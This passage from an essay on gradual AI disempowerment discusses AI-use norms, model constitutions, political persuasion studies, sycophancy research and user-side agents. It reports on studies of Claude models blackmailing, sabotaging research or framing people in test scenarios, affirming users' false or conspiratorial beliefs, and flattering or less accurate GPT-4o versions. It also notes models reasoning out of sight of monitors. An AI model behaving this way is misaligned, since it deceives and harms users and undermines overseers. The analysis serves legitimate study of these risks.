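A norm against AI can also weaken people's position in the economy. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants took an average of 278 seconds to finish a piece without AI and 180 seconds with it. At those speeds, a writer paid by the piece would have to charge 55% more to earn the same per hour without AI. At the American participants' speeds, it would be 44% more. These were very short pieces, and the AI only completed sentences. Systems that can do a whole job would put people who avoid them at a much larger disadvantage.

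Customers could make up the difference by paying more for human work. This would help the economic channel as well as culture, because workers can withhold work that customers insist a human do, which gives them leverage that a tax on AI revenue doesn't. Customers are most likely to pay more when the person is part of what they are buying, as with a concert or a portrait, and few will pay 55% more for a human-written letter from their insurance company.

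A premium for human work also rewards people who lie about using AI. Suppose AI-assisted pieces sell for £1 and human-made ones for £1.50. At the speeds of the Indian participants, a writer who avoids AI earns about £19.40 an hour, one who uses it openly earns about £20, and one who uses it secretly and claims the premium earns about £30. Once buyers suspect this is common, they will stop paying extra, and writers who avoid AI will lose the most.

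Bicchieri expects this kind of deceit when norms govern private behaviour, because people can support the rule in public and break it when nobody is looking. She suspects that such norms last longer than others because violations stay hidden, but may collapse quickly once people learn how common the violations are. People also avoid situations where a norm would apply. She cites an anthropologist's report that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and expect a favour in return. Similarly, a magazine editor who would have to reject AI-written articles may prefer not to ask who wrote a submission.

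Labelling laws might help by making AI use easier to detect, without letting officials judge what anyone writes. But if readers trust writers less for admitting to AI use, a law that relies on writers to label their own work gives them another reason to hide that use. Hidden use also defeats the purpose of the norm, because readers can't guard against an influence they don't know about.

A norm against writing with AI would also burden some writers more than others. A famous novelist can refuse to use AI and advertise the fact, but a freelancer writing in a second language may not be able to afford to. Indians in the experiment took 53% of their text from AI, compared with 42% for Americans, so a strict norm would probably burden the Indians more, even though AI was diluting their style.

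Norms therefore have a better chance where avoiding AI takes little sacrifice and is easy for others to see. Parents who agree to keep AI companions away from children under ten give up nothing they need to earn a living, and they can see whether their children's friends have one. A norm against all AI-assisted writing would be harder to sustain, because people who followed it would lose income to competitors who secretly used AI.

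## Can the design of AI systems help in all three channels?

People who follow a norm against using AI give up something useful. Better design might let them keep using AI and lose less influence. Since the same few models are now used in offices, ministries and private chats, a single design decision could help or do harm in all three channels.

The largest AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document Claude's constitution and released an expanded version in January 2026, while OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The companies train their models to follow these documents, but the models don't always do so.

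### Tools and agents for workers

A developer who wants workers to keep their leverage can build tools that need a skilled person. For example, an AI system for accountants could point out the entries in a client's tax return that look wrong and leave the accountant to decide, rather than file the return by itself.

Even the second kind of tool can eliminate jobs. If it lets each accountant handle 25 clients, a firm with 100 clients and ten accountants needs only four of them, and the other six keep their jobs only if the firm finds 150 more clients. The four who stay gain leverage, because a day's strike by any of them now holds up work for 25 clients instead of ten. They keep that leverage until a later version of the tool can be used to do the work without them.

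Tools can also help people build skills, though many models do this badly. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used *HumanAgencyBench* to test 25 models on six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives. For each behaviour, one OpenAI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another marked the replies against a list of faults. In one set, the users were students who asked for help with a problem but not for the answer. The average score was 33.5%, because most models explained the method and then gave the answer.

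Models have improved more at asking what a user means before starting work. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on this, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all now more than a year old, scored between 62% and 81%.

The other design choice for this channel is an agent that bargains for its user, like the AI "delegates" that Kulveit and colleagues propose. In *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, Boulos (2025) gives the example of an airline that uses a pricing algorithm to try to get as much as it can from each customer. The customer's own agent could counter this by comparing dates and airlines.

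This works because the customer can fly with another airline. An agent that bargained for the bank analyst whose work an AI system can do for $10,000 could make no such threat, however well it negotiated.

### Models that refuse to help take power

For the political channel, developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize or entrench power. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks (quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). Anthropic compares this to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Kulveit and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to remove the check that such soldiers provide, and Anthropic is trying to rebuild it.

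The comparison is imperfect because soldiers decide separately, while 50 copies of one model will mostly decide alike. Even if the model refuses 95% of unlawful orders, one in 20 goes through. If a single refusal is enough to stop an order, that is about ten times as many as would get past 50 people who each have a 10% chance of refusing. A ruler could also switch to a more obedient model.

Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity. Such a rule might prevent a single terrible act, but gradual disempowerment consists of millions of ordinary tasks, none of which disempowers humanity on its own.

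It is also unclear what holds Anthropic to its own rules. A critique in Lawfare argues that a real constitution "sets limits on the ruler's power to protect the ruled", and that Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make the text hard to amend, because it will need to change, but Anthropic has left open how that should happen. This is the commitment problem again, since a company can train a model to refuse an illegitimate order and later train the refusal out. Publishing the text helps a little because outsiders can see when it changes, but they still can't see when the training changes.

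A model that refuses too readily can put a company's idea of legitimacy above the decisions of elected lawmakers. This would happen if a parliament lawfully postponed an election after a flood and the model wouldn't help officials reschedule it. Refusal is safest in clear cases, such as requests to falsify a vote count.

### How training affects political persuasion

A model that would never help with a coup can still sway voters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much a model's design affects its persuasiveness. They had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 models instructed to argue for one side of a political issue. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no such conversation.

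Models instructed only to be persuasive moved people's views by 8.3 points. Instructing them to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, while giving them personal information about the user added less than half a point.

The developer's training could make a larger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. The team estimates that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. A follow-up to an earlier experiment in the study found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

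The more persuasive version's share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. When instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive, though. When told to make things up, a Llama model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Another kind of training, in which Llama models learned to copy successful conversations, raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. Developers therefore have some room to make models more truthful without making them less convincing, but a truthful model that convinces people still influences them.

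The participants were recruited, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. A more serious limit on design is that anyone can retrain an open model. Hackenburg's team took a small Llama model and used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's constitution cannot prevent a campaign from doing the same.

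### What users approve of

In the cultural channel, the main design choice is whether an assistant flatters people and decides for them or helps them work out what they think. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to encourage more reliance than is good for the user.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations from "none" to "severe".

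Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. The combined rate for moderate and severe cases of all three kinds was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% in those about software development.

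In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In others, it wrote people's romantic messages word for word. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Claude seldom invented the false beliefs and more often agreed with ones users already held.

Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell well below average only where users had apparently acted or judged against their own values. The researchers identified many of those cases by the user's expressions of regret, so the low ratings are less reassuring than they look.

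This matters because developers use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad behaviour, generated 32 replies to each and checked which ones the preference model scored highly. Its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering replies much. So Anthropic's training was better than raw user ratings would suggest, but on this test it didn't encourage models to support people's own judgement.

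The study covers only single conversations with one company's product, and it relied on Claude to rate them. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. The share of worrying conversations in the rated sample rose during 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the users had changed.

HumanAgencyBench also compares companies, and none did well at everything. Anthropic's models were the best at leaving important decisions to the user (59.5%, against 17.8% for xAI's) but the worst at respecting unusual values, such as a user's willingness to give up money for the sake of a palindrome.

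The right answer is also hard to determine. Some people knowingly want an AI companion, yet a model loses points on the benchmark if it agrees to be one. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to mark some of the replies, each person's agreement with the others averaged only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A developer who designs for users' independence has to choose one contested idea of it, much like an official defining neutral AI.

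### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

No developer can train a model on every situation it will meet, so published rules matter only if training carries over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in made-up scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

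| Extra training | Training data (millions of tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of Claude behaving well in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with Claude reasoning about its ethics | about 30 | 3% |
| More of these examples with ethical reasoning | 85 | 1% |
| Examples of Claude advising users on their ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

The encouraging result is in the last row, where Claude was trained on conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Claude's own conduct still improved as much as it did with 28 times more training on near-copies of the test. Training on near-copies mostly taught Claude to pass the test, while the advice training also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit.

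The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour was 19% when Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. The wording of a constitution may also have large effects. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different rules.

But before the extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI system in it wasn't called Claude. Companies often give the assistants they build on Claude a different name, so this could matter outside tests.

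Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account from the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov's team tried many sets of training data and reported which ones worked best.

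Researchers are getting quicker at fixing failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers.

Benchmarks could measure all of those failures, but there are hardly any good benchmarks for gradual disempowerment. HumanAgencyBench is an early attempt, and it warns developers not to train models to score well on it. A model's refusal to help entrench a government is even harder to test, because nobody can stage a realistic coup to see how the model responds.

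### Good behaviour can make replacement easier

Even if AI systems behaved perfectly, most of the economic problem would remain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells its models to refuse a task because a person used to do it, and both sell their models to businesses for such work.

Better behaviour by AI systems can even speed up the replacement of people, a harmful spillover from design that grows as the design improves. Suppose an insurer employs 20 people to check an AI system's decisions because the system sometimes invents reasons for rejecting claims. If the developer makes the system honest, the insurer may need only two checkers. Customers would get fairer decisions, but 18 people would lose their jobs. A ministry might likewise keep experienced officials only as long as it distrusts its AI.

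Sharma and colleagues point out that AI can affect the economy before it replaces anyone. People who use AI may produce work that no longer reflects their values and still outcompete people who don't use it. A copywriter who sends out whatever Claude drafts could win contracts over one who thinks each piece through.

Competition may also hurt the developers who take the most care. If an assistant that questions its users lost 2% of them each month to a more flattering rival, it would lose just over half in three years. But users who give flattering answers a thumbs-up wouldn't necessarily switch assistants to get them. And when the buyer isn't the user, as when a school buys an assistant for its pupils, the buyer can insist on one that the users like less.

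### When one mistake reaches everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users so much that many complained. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A law or a norm would have taken far longer to change, so central control has an advantage when a mistake is obvious. The loss of accuracy in the March 2025 version of the same model was much harder to see. Hackenburg and colleagues found it by checking 466,769 claims.

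Claude's behaviour has changed just as sharply between versions. On HumanAgencyBench, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% at turning down roles such as girlfriend or financial adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Anyone who relied on the older models to discourage attachment lost most of that protection when they upgraded.

Relying on design in all three channels is therefore risky. If a tax, a law and a norm each have a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail in the same decade is 0.1%. If all three channels instead depend on one developer's model, and it has the same 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that they fail together is 10%. The model could go wrong because of an error, a new owner, or a government that makes the company change it.

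Competing developers would reduce that danger by making complete failures much rarer, though partial failures would become more common. If four equally popular models each had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did, but only a one in 10,000 chance that all four did.

The models aren't really independent, however, because developers train them on much of the same text, including text that other models wrote, and users everywhere seem to reward flattery. On HumanAgencyBench, the 25 models averaged below 45% on each of the six behaviours, which suggests that they share weaknesses.

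### Agents on the user's side

Another way to spread the risk is to give people agents that they choose and control. A social media company might want its feed to keep users scrolling, but a user's own agent could filter the feed to show what that person wants to see. If the company changed its algorithm for the worse, the agent could still filter the feed.

Boulos argues that platforms are preventing this. Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools. Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed its terms to stop companies such as the AI search company Glean from using Slack data. Boulos therefore wants people to have a legal right to access their own data and the digital systems they depend on, using any software.

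In Boulos's view, existing law doesn't provide this. Antitrust law deals with abuses by a monopoly, but here a whole industry follows the same practice. Anti-discrimination law protects particular groups, and the platforms shut out everyone's agents. The ACCESS Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Senate, would partly provide it by requiring large platforms to build interfaces through which a user's agent could examine, and perhaps remove, the data they hold on that user.

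Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, a company that makes tools for AI agents, and so has an interest in the outcome. The argument is still sound as far as it goes, because an agent that can't reach a shop's prices can't bargain with the shop. But access also has dangers. Boulos notes that senators first drafted the ACCESS Act after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a quiz app that Facebook had allowed onto its platform. A right of access would need strict limits on what an agent's maker can do with the data the agent sees.

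User-side agents also spread the risk less than their number suggests. A hundred start-ups may sell loyal agents that all run on Claude or GPT, and one bad update would affect most of them on the same day. Agents that run on open models avoid this, but the agents' makers can secretly retrain those models, as the Llama experiment shows, so users would need a way to check whose interests an agent serves.

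Boulos thinks Lessig was half right about the internet. Code did become a threat to liberty, but markets made the threat worse and norms hardly restrained it, which leaves law as the last resort. If so, the most promising design for the economic channel depends on a statute, the ACCESS Act. Congress would have to pass it, and Meta, one of the companies with the most to lose from it, spends millions of dollars a quarter lobbying Congress.
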